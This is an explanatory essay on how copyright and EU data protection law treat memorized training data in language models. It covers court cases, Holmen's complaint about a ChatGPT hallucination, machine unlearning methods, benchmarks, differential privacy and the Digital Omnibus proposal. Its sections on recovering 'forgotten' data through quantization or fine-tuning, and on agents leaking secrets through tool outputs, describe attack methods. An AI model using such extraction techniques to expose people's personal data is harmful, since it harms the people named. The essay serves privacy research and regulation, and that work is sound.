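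Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, says that Google trained the models behind the Gemini chatbot on Like Company's articles, and that Gemini reproduced the articles between June 2023 and May 2024. A Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice of the European Union four questions, two of them about training. Advocate General Szpunar advises the Court not to answer those two, according to its press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, which the publishers' right covers.

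Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses the training questions anyway to help the Court. He treats "the trained model in itself" separately from training, which matters because a developer can copy an article many times during training without the finished weights retaining any of it. But he warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases, so his opinion is weak authority for either side on what weights contain. If the Court follows his advice, it will decide the case without settling that question or reviewing the Munich court's reading of EU law.

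The rest of the opinion is about articles that Gemini finds on the web while answering a question (retrieval-augmented generation). Szpunar thinks reusing articles in this way can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Because a chatbot with web search can repeat a text that its model never memorized, tests for memorized articles or addresses have to be run with web search switched off.

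### How easy extraction has to be

No US court has yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it memorized. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on copyrighted works. Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will look at how the model behaves and find a copy of a particular work only if that work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

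Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. A computer file qualifies even though it consists only of ones and zeros. Microsoft Word does not contain *Hamlet*, because a user who wants to produce the play with it has to type in the whole text. The important difference, according to Lemley and Cooper, is how much a person has to put in to get the work out, which for a stored file is only its name.

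Llama 3.1 70B comes close to storing *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* as a file would. When Lemley, Cooper and their colleagues gave it a short snippet from the opening, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book each time they ran the prompt. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in the weights, or at least near-perfect instructions for making one. Anyone who downloads the model would then be copying the book too, even if they only use it to summarise emails. A developer that publishes its weights would face more liability than one that keeps them on its own servers, which Lemley and Cooper consider poor policy.

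Lemley and Cooper are less certain about a text that a model produces once in 1,000 attempts. A model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it cannot store them all. If the other 999 answers were not in the model, it seems odd to say that the thousandth was. But each of those 999 might have had a probability of one in 100 million, which would make the memorized text 100,000 times more likely than any of them. They tentatively conclude that such a text is probably not a copy in the legal sense, even though the model has memorized it.

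The same reasoning would exclude a 50-token passage that takes a billion attempts on average to extract. The model would still have memorized the passage, since models give unseen prose far lower probabilities than one in a billion. But a billion attempts would take nearly twelve days at a thousand a second, and would cost about $8,000 at the price in the attack that the Hamburg Commissioner discusses. They would have a 63% chance of producing the passage. If it came from a published novel, buying the book would be much easier.

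The number of attempts depends on the decoding method, however. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 66%, sampling would produce a 50-token passage about once in a billion attempts, but greedy decoding would print it on the first. A court applying Lemley and Cooper's test should probably count any method that a person with the weights could easily run. A passage would really need a billion attempts only if the correct token were often the model's second or third most likely token.

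Lemley and Cooper accept that new extraction methods could also change the answer. A model might contain no copy of a novel this year and contain one next year, although nobody has changed its weights. That is a strange result for a rule about what an object contains, and they call their own conclusion unsatisfying as policy. The rule's advantage is that it matches what copyright owners can prove. The Munich court did not have to address this problem because the lyrics were easy to extract.

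### From copies to personal data

The Munich ruling matters for data law mainly because it rejects the idea that information has to be stored in one place to be in a model. If a lyric can be present as probabilities spread over many weights, so can an address, which undermines the Hamburg Commissioner's argument from tokens. The ruling does not bind data protection authorities, though, and copyright's test of whether someone has reproduced protected expression differs from the GDPR's test of whether information relates to an identifiable person.

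Suppose a woman publishes a 600-word essay under her own name about living with epilepsy, and a developer trains a model on it. When someone enters her first sentence, the model prints the rest word for word. The weights contain a copy under both the Munich court's reasoning and Lemley and Cooper's test. They also contain personal data under the EDPB's test for anonymity, since anyone can obtain information about her by querying the model.

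Suppose the model cannot reproduce any sentence of the essay but, when asked what condition she has, answers "epilepsy" far more often than it does for similar people whose pages were not in its training data. Copyright does not protect this answer, because a diagnosis is a fact and one word is not an original expression. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that facts also remain free to use under Szpunar's approach to news summaries. The answer is too short to meet the 50-token minimum as well. Under the GDPR, however, the answer is specially protected health data about a named person.

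The copyright and the data protection rights may also belong to different people. If a newspaper had interviewed the woman, it would normally hold the copyright in the article and could license the text to the developer, but the licence would not give the developer a legal ground for processing her health data. In *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, the law firm HÄRTING sees good arguments that AI providers will need licences from collecting societies when they cannot rule out memorization. Such licences would pay songwriters and publishers but would not help the people whose details appear in the texts.

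Copyright and data protection law also seem to differ in how hard information can be to extract and still count as being in the model. Lemley and Cooper doubt that users would try a prompt 1,000 times for a text they can get elsewhere, and suggest that a US court might treat a copy that hard to reach as too trivial to infringe. But a man looking for a former partner's address may have nowhere else to get it, and the queries cost almost nothing. A model that reveals her address once in 1,000 answers could therefore contain personal data, even if a model that reproduces a poem equally rarely might not contain a copy of it under copyright law.

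If only one attempt in a billion produces the right address, copyright and data protection law may again lead to the same result. An outsider could hardly tell which address was right, so an authority might well call the risk insignificant for anyone but the developer, which can calculate the address's probability from the weights. A court's finding that a model contains no copy of a text would therefore not prove that the model is anonymous, especially for the company that trained it.

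## Erasure requests and the limits of machine unlearning

People can ask a developer to correct or erase their personal data in a model. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, wanted ChatGPT to stop calling him a murderer. When he typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it answered that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. noyb (2025), a Vienna privacy organisation that filed a complaint on his behalf, points out that the answer got his home town and the number of his sons right and came close on an age gap between them.

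These details suggest that the model had memorized something about him, but the evidence is weak. His home town, Trondheim, is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model inventing a Norwegian family could name it by chance. Only a matched comparison with Norwegians outside the training data could distinguish memorization from chance.

### Three rights and one month to answer

Under the GDPR, Holmen can ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds on him and for any available information about their source. He can have inaccurate data corrected. He can also have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, unless the company needs the data for a purpose such as exercising freedom of expression or meeting a legal obligation. The company has one month to respond and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month.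 The right to erasure has no exception for data that are hard to remove, although a pending EU proposal would create one for some data whose removal from a model would take disproportionate effort.

OpenAI can search its account records and training data for Holmen's name, but it cannot list what a model's weights encode about him. It could prompt the model with his name many times and send him the answers, though other prompts might produce more information.

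Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In an earlier case, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birth date for a public figure, and OpenAI refused to correct or erase it. OpenAI offered to block answers to prompts containing his name, but said that this would also block everything else about him. It disclosed nothing about the data it had processed on him or where they came from.

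OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) still does not promise to correct the model. The company considers requests about inaccurate answers in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". It normally deletes chats within 30 days of a user's request, but not chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account for use in improving its models.

noyb filed Holmen's complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It relied only on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires a company to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false answer and fine-tune its model, and suggested a fine. It also argued that OpenAI's Irish office mostly handled sales, so the Norwegian authority could deal with the American company directly. By the end of June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection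 Commission had nevertheless become the lead authority. The case page kept by noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the filing.

ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI says the case concerns an earlier version and that it has since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

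The authority may also have to decide whether an invented story is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer gave a date, a place and a prison sentence, so a reader would probably take it as fact.

Even if Holmen wins, there may be little to erase. Presumably no document in the training data says that he killed his sons, and the model generated the story from general patterns in crime reporting. Deleting every page that mentions him would remove the true details and leave the model just as able to generate false ones. Erasure makes more sense for a woman whose phone number a model has memorized from a sports club's website, because there is a specific page to remove.

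### Retraining without her page

The most thorough way to remove her number is to delete the page from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, which researchers often call the "gold standard". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts the phrase in quotation marks because retraining guarantees less than people assume.

Retraining without the deleted page does guarantee that the page had no effect on the new weights. But the developer first has to find every page that contains the number, including copies that identify her only as "the club treasurer". It must also decide how much to delete. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a man who asks a developer to remove photographs of him, where the developer could delete only portraits, or also family pictures and holiday snaps in which he stands in the background.

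Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 70B took about 7 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, retraining it would cost $14 million and take 18 days on 16,000 processors. This would only just fit within the GDPR's one-month deadline, because the developer would also have to find the requester's data, repeat the model's conversational training and test the result. Even if the developer handled each month's requests in a single run, it would spend $168 million a year at that price.

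Retraining also does not guarantee that the new model will never print her number. The number may still be in the training data on a page the developer missed, or the model may infer it from a fax number in the prompt. A user can also paste the old page into a chat and ask about it.

### Training in shards

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for it. In the best-known method, SISA, the developer divides the training documents into separate groups called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions to answer a user. With ten shards, her page is in only one, so the developer can honour her request by retraining one model on a tenth of the data. The result carries the same guarantee as full retraining.

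The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If r requests each concern one document in a random shard, and there are S shards, the average number of shards to retrain is:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ʳ)

Ten erasure requests spread randomly across ten shards would affect 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, shards on average. A hundred requests would almost certainly affect all ten. A single request from a woman mentioned on ten scattered pages would also affect about 6.5 shards on average. A developer can avoid this for chats by keeping each user's chats in one shard, but it usually cannot tell which web pages concern the same person.

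Each model also learns from only a tenth of the text, which would probably make it worse, and the developer has to run all ten to answer every prompt. Bogen and colleagues add that developers cannot apply the method to a model already trained in the usual way.

It suits fine-tuning better. A software company that serves fifty clinics with one downloaded model could train a separate file of extra weights on each clinic's notes. When a clinic's contract ended, the company could delete that clinic's file without affecting the other forty-nine. However, the clinics would no longer benefit from one another's notes.

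### Changing the weights of a finished model

Most research on machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining altogether. The developer collects a forget set, such as the sports club's page, and a retain set of other text on which the model should keep working as before. It then trains the model a little further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual objective, in which θ stands for the model's weights:

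minimise L_forget(θ) + α × L_retain(θ)

L_forget penalizes the model for remembering the forget set, L_retain penalizes it for getting worse on everything else, and α sets the balance between them. The retain penalty is often the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a measure of how far the model's predictions on that set have moved from the original ones.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by pushing down the model's probability of the correct text, P_θ(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the continuation:

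L_forget = average of log P_θ(y | x) over the forget set

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability that the model assigns to the data to be forgotten. This value has no lower limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point and can keep changing the weights until the model writes nonsense. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which gradient ascent without a retain penalty destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness. Adding the penalty cut that loss to 18%.

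**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** treats the forget set as answers that people have rejected. It compares the current probability with the original model's probability, P₀:

L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (P_θ(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β)

Here β is a positive number the developer chooses. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the updates weaken as the model forgets. At the start, NPO's updates are as strong as gradient ascent's. With β = 1, they are 18% as strong once the probability is a tenth of the original, and 2% as strong once it is a hundredth.

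**Representation misdirection (RMU)** acts on the model's intermediate calculations. At a chosen layer, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, written h. RMU pushes that list towards a meaningless target for forgotten text and holds it still for other text:

L_forget = average of ‖h_θ − c × u‖² on the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h_θ − h₀‖² on the retain set

The target is a random direction u multiplied by a fixed size c, and h₀ is the original model's list. After training, prompts about the forgotten subject should scramble the model's calculations and so produce useless answers.

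These formulas reward a model for giving the number a low probability or scrambling its calculations when it processes the forget set. None of them measures whether the weights still encode the number in a form that another prompt or a little more training could recover.

### The scores on TOFU and MUSE

TOFU is one of two benchmarks from 2024 that became the usual tests of unlearning. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget some of them. They also train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. For each question, they calculate how probable each model finds wrong answers compared with the right one. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' results look alike (Yu, Jiang et al., 2026, *K-Bench*).

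TOFU's great strength is that it compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data, which is possible only because the invented authors add so little training. In the smallest version, the model has to forget two authors, and the statistical test uses only 40 questions, so it can easily miss a real difference between the two models. Yu and colleagues note that a model can also score well by refusing to answer.

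MUSE tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It checks whether the model still continues a passage word for word, answers questions about it, and works properly on other material. It also checks whether an attacker could tell that the passages had been in the training data. A model can fail this test by forgetting too much. If it performs far worse on one person's page than on pages it was never trained on, an attacker can infer that the page was removed. The remaining two tests cover removing large amounts of data and handling repeated requests.

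Neither benchmark tests what happens if someone trains the model further, according to Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*.

### Forgotten text that came back

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary compression can undo unlearning. People who run models on their own computers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks Llama 3.1 70B from about 140 gigabytes to 35. The team applied two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, to the MUSE texts, with and without retain penalties. The models trained with a retain penalty kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but had 83% of it after 4-bit compression. In one case involving the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to 89%.

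The cause is rounding. Compression to N bits replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size:

step = largest weight in the group / 2^(N−1)

Suppose a model's largest weight is 0.8. Quantization to 4 bits then rounds weights to multiples of 0.8/8 = 0.1. If unlearning changed another weight from 0.237 to 0.231, both values round to 0.2, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, so the values stay different. Unlearning methods make tiny changes to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues got better results by making larger changes to selected parts of the model, but the outcome depended heavily on the settings.

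Light retraining also brings knowledge back. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a model on some of the facts it should have lost, then asks about other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. Since the fine-tuning had not supplied the answers, they must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger also found that tests on facts recently added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

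This can happen without an attacker. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning a model on unrelated, harmless tasks can also undo unlearning. A company that adapts a published model to write product descriptions might restore the woman's phone number without knowing it.

### The strongest results of 2026

Several teams have made progress on unlearning that survives compression. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and concentrate the unlearning in a small set of added weights, so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method that held up fairly well on MUSE. After 4-bit compression, the unlearned model's score for knowledge of the Harry Potter books fell from 30.9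 to 25.5, where lower means less knowledge. Its score for the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, so some of that knowledge returned.

Further training is a harder test of unlearning. *BLADE* (2026) reports almost perfect forgetting on a version of the TOFU benchmark, where an AI judge rated the remaining leakage at 0.01, compared with 0.62 for the next best method and at least 1.23 for common methods. But the method performed worse after one round of fine-tuning on the forgotten material.

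RepSelect, the method of Sondej and colleagues, has the best published results against this kind of attack. To find out why fine-tuning reverses other methods, they first split the model's internal response to dangerous biology texts into directions, ranked by strength. The strongest directions corresponded to common English words and words like "virus" and "RNA", which also appear in harmless text, while weaker ones corresponded to specific laboratory techniques. Four standard methods made 33–41% of their measured change along the 50 strongest directions. An attacker's fine-tuning made 34% of its change along the same directions, so it could easily reverse their changes. RepSelect damps the strongest directions before it changes the weights, and makes only about 6% of its change along them.

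The team compared RepSelect with five other unlearning methods on three models and five kinds of material, including facts about real people. Each method had to stop once it had changed the model's general predictions by a small fixed amount. To simulate an attack, the team then fine-tuned the models on similar material for ten rounds and took the attacker's best result. In all 15 comparisons, RepSelect reduced the probability of the forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best other method.

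That multiple partly reflects how little the rivals achieved under such a tight limit, since two of them barely changed the probability of the biology answers. A given reduction in per-token probability also has less effect on short pieces of personal data than on long answers. In the test on text about animal abuse, the per-token probability fell by 13% after the attack. Over a 50-token answer, this leaves 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of the original probability. Over a ten-digit phone number with one token per digit, it would leave 0.87¹⁰, or 25%. A model that used to give the woman's number 35% of the time would still give it about 9% of the time.

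Yu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from tests on made-up personal details, such as dates of birth. They trained the details into a model, applied twenty published unlearning methods that change the weights, and then ran the model as an agent that could reason step by step and use tools. None of the twenty demonstrably removed the details. Some models still gave them when asked, others stopped working properly, and one refused to answer, but there was no evidence that it had lost them. The only approach that selectively blocked the details left the weights unchanged and corrupted the prompt before it reached the model. The best method also differed between models, so a developer cannot simply adopt the top method in a published ranking.

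### What a filter leaves behind

An output filter is much quicker to install than any of these methods and can take effect the day a request arrives. OpenAI offered to use one to block answers about the public figure. A filter also works against an invented story like Holmen's, for which there may be no memorized data to unlearn.

However, the woman's number stays in the weights. A filter on her name will miss a question about "the treasurer of the sports club" and will also block answers about other people with the same name. A filter on the number itself is more precise but can miss it if the model writes the digits as words.

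A filter on the final answer may miss personal data that the system shows elsewhere. Yu and colleagues asked an agent for a fictional man's birth date, which was in a database the agent could search. One method removed the date from the answer, but it still appeared word for word in the search tool's output. Across tests in which the secret was in the prompt or a searchable store, the agents revealed it in 22–86% of queries. TOFU and MUSE would not have detected these leaks, because they test only what the weights contain.

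Instead of a readable copy of the woman's phone number, the developer could store a scrambled version, called a hash, and have the filter compare it with the hash of every number in the output. But there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The developer could still recognise her number, however, so it would still be holding personal data about her.

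### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two aims. Removal means that particular training data no longer influence the weights. Suppression means that the model or the software around it is less likely to produce certain outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. A filter suppresses the woman's number without removing it. Retraining can remove the influence of her page, but the model may still produce the number if it also appeared elsewhere in the training data.

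For privacy, they distinguish three requests that a person might make:

- delete my documents from the training data
- stop the system from printing them, or anything like them
- stop it from working out private facts about me from what it learned about other people

The right response depends on her complaint. If she objects that a company trained on her page without a legal ground, the company should remove the page, and a filter would not address her objection. If she is afraid of a former partner who is looking for her, stopping the output matters most. Retraining without her documents would do nothing about the third request.

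Perhaps the closest legal precedent for suppressing personal data with output filters is a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice let Google remove links from search results within the EU without removing them from every version of its search engine. The comparison favours filters, but it is imperfect because Google's results link to pages that other people publish, whereas the developer's model weights contain the information itself.

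They conclude that courts and regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, not whether the result is perfect. Several of them worked for AI developers, which would benefit from this standard. But their technical point does not depend on the standard, and Deeb and Roger's results support that point. The paper that proposes this standard also predicted that unlearning methods would probably not improve much soon. RepSelect is some evidence against that prediction, but it only makes recovery less likely and does not prove that the data are gone.

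### How could a regulator check?

Suppose the developer tells the woman that it has erased her number from the model, and she asks a data protection authority to check. If the authority asked the chatbot for her number 1,000 times with the same prompt and never saw it, the authority could be 95% confident that the prompt produces the number less than about 0.3% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. The test would give little evidence about other prompts, and none about whether the developer had changed the weights or a filter.

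The authority could learn much more with access to the weights. It could turn off the filter and run a matched comparison on her number, then repeat the comparison after compressing the model to 4 bits. It could also fine-tune the model on other people's details from the same website and see whether the model produced hers again.

The last test needs controls because fine-tuning may make a model better at producing phone numbers in general. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, counts recovery as evidence of incomplete forgetting only if answers on a matched control set have not improved similarly. It also uses separate data for the attack and the test.

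*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures of unlearning on 150 unlearned models. After 4-bit compression, many models scored lower on some common measures, possibly only because compression had damaged them. An authority that relied on one such score could mistake this damage for successful unlearning.

The ideal comparison is with a model retrained without her page, but developers use approximate unlearning to avoid that retraining. The authority could instead use invented people, as Wei and colleagues did. Before training, the developer would add pages containing these people's random phone numbers, and the authority would later ask it to erase some of those pages. If the authority could still recover the erased numbers, it would have good reason to doubt the method. The test would show how well the method works in general, but would not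 prove that it worked for the woman.

Checking an erasure is easier when the developer has retrained the model or one of its shards. The authority can then inspect the training files and logs to see whether they include the page, just as the FTC can rely on company records when it orders a whole model deleted. Approximate unlearning leaves no such proof, and any later update could make the model output the number again, so the authority might have to retest the model after each update.

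### Limiting memorization from the start

Differential privacy makes erasure less necessary by limiting how much a model can learn from any one piece of data. The definition compares two training runs. Dataset D includes the woman's page, and D′ is identical except that the page is missing or blank. Because training involves random choices, each dataset could produce many different models. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any such pair of datasets and any set S of possible results:

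Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means that including the page barely changes how likely any result is. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions to the limit set by ε. One possible result is that the model prints her phone number, so the definition limits how much more likely her page can make that.

A developer usually achieves this by changing how training adjusts the weights. It calculates each example's adjustment and scales it down if it exceeds a maximum size, then adds the adjustments together and mixes in random noise. The model still learns patterns that appear in many thousands of examples, but mostly does not learn those that appear in only one.

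### What VaultGemma guaranteed

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights and at the time the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means that training on a page can make any result at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, plus δ. If a model with this guarantee had a one in ten billion chance of printing the woman's number without her page, training on the page could raise the chance to at most about one in 1.2 billion.

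Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing small differences. It found no memorization, although every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. This test would not detect a memorized phone number, but the differential privacy guarantee also covers short details.

Training VaultGemma with differential privacy caused a large loss in quality. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the larger version of GPT-2 from 2019.

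| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that VaultGemma is about five years behind ordinary models. Its biggest relative loss was on trivia, probably because a trivia answer, like a private person's phone number, may appear on only a few pages.

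The guarantee also covers only the training done with differential privacy. If a hospital fine-tunes an ordinary model on patient notes with differential privacy, the guarantee protects the patients but not the people in the original web data. If it fine-tunes VaultGemma on the notes without differential privacy, the reverse is true.

### People who appear more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. The developers split long documents into several sequences. They sampled most documents fewer than three times, but some as many as seven. Identical sequences count as separate.

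If a person's data appear in k sequences, a weaker guarantee still holds. The limit e^ε becomes e^(kε), and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The table applies this to the ten-digit number, again assuming a one in ten billion chance without her data.

| Sequences containing her number | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 1 in 7,100 |
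| 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | No limit |

If the prompt includes the area code, a lucky guess is more likely, and the guarantee no longer offers any protection at nine sequences. These are worst cases, and the real risk is probably far lower, but differential privacy is meant to offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on guesses about the real risk.

The problem is serious for medical records. Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment used an average of 14 clinical notes per patient. Even if every note fitted in one sequence, a guarantee of ε = 2 per note would give almost no formal protection to a detail that a doctor had copied into all 14. A clinic knows which notes belong to whom, so it could solve this by treating all of one patient's notes as a single unit. It would then need more noise, or more patients to keep the same quality. A developer that trains on the web cannot easily do the same, because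 people write about one another without identifying numbers, and one page may mention dozens of people.

### Fewer memorized facts, more invented ones

A model prevented from memorizing facts may make them up instead. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after the end of its original training data. They had it write articles on the same topics and checked the claims against the real articles. For articles about AI products, 32.9% of the claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had gained nothing measurable from the new articles. For science articles, the corresponding figures were 52.1%, 56.1%, 53.6% and 53.5%.

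These differences are modest, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 on the AI articles was not statistically significant when the team averaged by topic. An automatic system judged the claims, but human reviewers found the same pattern. Among the better articles, the reviewers found that the source supported 54% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after fine-tuning with differential privacy. VaultGemma also made more false claims than the ordinary Gemma models.

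The team found that differential privacy spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. The model learned a fact only after it appeared several times, and under stricter settings it did not learn the fact even at the highest frequencies they tried. This protects most private people, who appear rarely in training data, but the model may still answer when a user asks about one of them. If a developer used differential privacy to keep details of Holmen's family out of its model, the model might be less likely to name his home town but no less likely to call him a murderer. The accuracy principle on which his complaint rests would still apply to that answer.

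## The EU proposal to amend the GDPR for AI

A developer that finds a private fact in a trained model can retrain the model, which may cost millions, or use unlearning or a filter, which may leave the fact in the weights. The GDPR has no rule on when unlearning or a filter is enough. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed such a rule for sensitive data such as health information.

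The rule is in the data part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A separate part, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, but the data part is still a proposal. The Commission presented its changes as technical ones that would make compliance cheaper without lowering the standard of protection, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states meet, agreed on its own version on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

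| Subject | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information relating to an identifiable person | Adds that information is not personal for a holder that cannot reasonably identify the person | Wording unchanged, with a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
| Training and running AI without consent | Possible on the ground of legitimate interest, but disputed | Article 88c confirms this ground | Article 88bis confirms it and refers to safeguards and the right to object |
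| Sensitive data collected by accident | Banned unless an exception applies, and no exception is specific to AI | Remove the data or, if that takes disproportionate effort, keep them out of outputs | Delete the data or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs |

### The definition of personal data

The Commission proposed adding to the definition of personal data that information is not personal for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person". Each holder would consider only the means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The possibility that a later recipient could identify the person would not make the information personal for the current holder. The wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft that contains the Commission's proposal and the member states'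 first changes to it.

Suppose an AI company buys a clinic's notes, in which codes replace the patients' names, and only the clinic can match the codes to names. The company trains a model that memorizes some of the notes, then publishes the model. A neighbour recognises one patient from details in the model's output. Under the Commission's proposed definition, the company could argue that neither the notes nor the weights were ever personal data in its hands, because it could not identify anyone. The change would help the company much less if the model printed a woman's name and address, since anyone can identify her from those.

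The Commission based its wording on the Court of Justice's case law, including the principle in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The EDPB and the EDPS nevertheless opposed the wording in a joint opinion quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and recommended that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to a plan to let the Commission decide, through later technical rules, when pseudonymised data stop being personal. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

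The Council dropped the new definition in February and kept the present wording in October, but its new Article 25a retains part of the idea. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), pseudonymised data would not be personal for an outside recipient who cannot identify the people in them. If that recipient passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again. A company that processes data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR.

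In the example, the AI company could still treat the notes as outside the GDPR while training the model. Publishing the model might be different, because people who know the patient could then obtain a memorized note. That depends on whether a note encoded in weights still counts as pseudonymised data. The EDPB's promised guidance on pseudonymisation would help answer that question.

Neither side is fully satisfied. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a blog post that favoured the Commission's definition, criticised an earlier Council draft for moving most of the reform into recitals (the non-binding explanatory passages in EU laws) and EDPB guidance. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, welcomes the withdrawal of the new definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata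 till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

### Legitimate interest for AI

Many developers already rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data. The balancing test it requires depends on the facts of each case, so a developer cannot be sure that a regulator will agree with its assessment.

The Commission's proposed Article 88c would confirm that developers may use this ground to develop and operate AI. The accompanying recitals would keep all the usual conditions. Regulators would consider whether the AI benefits society, what people could reasonably expect, and whether the developer respects signals on websites that limit the use of their content for AI. They would also consider the developer's measures against "regurgitation", the reproduction of training data, as the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping already suggest.

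The Council deleted the article in a draft of May 2026 and restored it in October as Article 88bis. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls the codification a genuine gain because uncertainty about the legal ground has held back European AI development, but warns that other parts of the package could bring the uncertainty back. The codification would help companies that want to know, before spending millions on training, that they do not need the consent of everyone mentioned in their data, most of whom they could not contact.

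noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the article goes much further than clarification and would in effect presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights. The article would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and things they wrote in chats or on social media decades ago. Because it applies to processing "in the context of AI", noyb expects companies to claim it for any project with some AI component. The companies with the most stored data would gain most, and these are mainly large American ones. The organisation also objects that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

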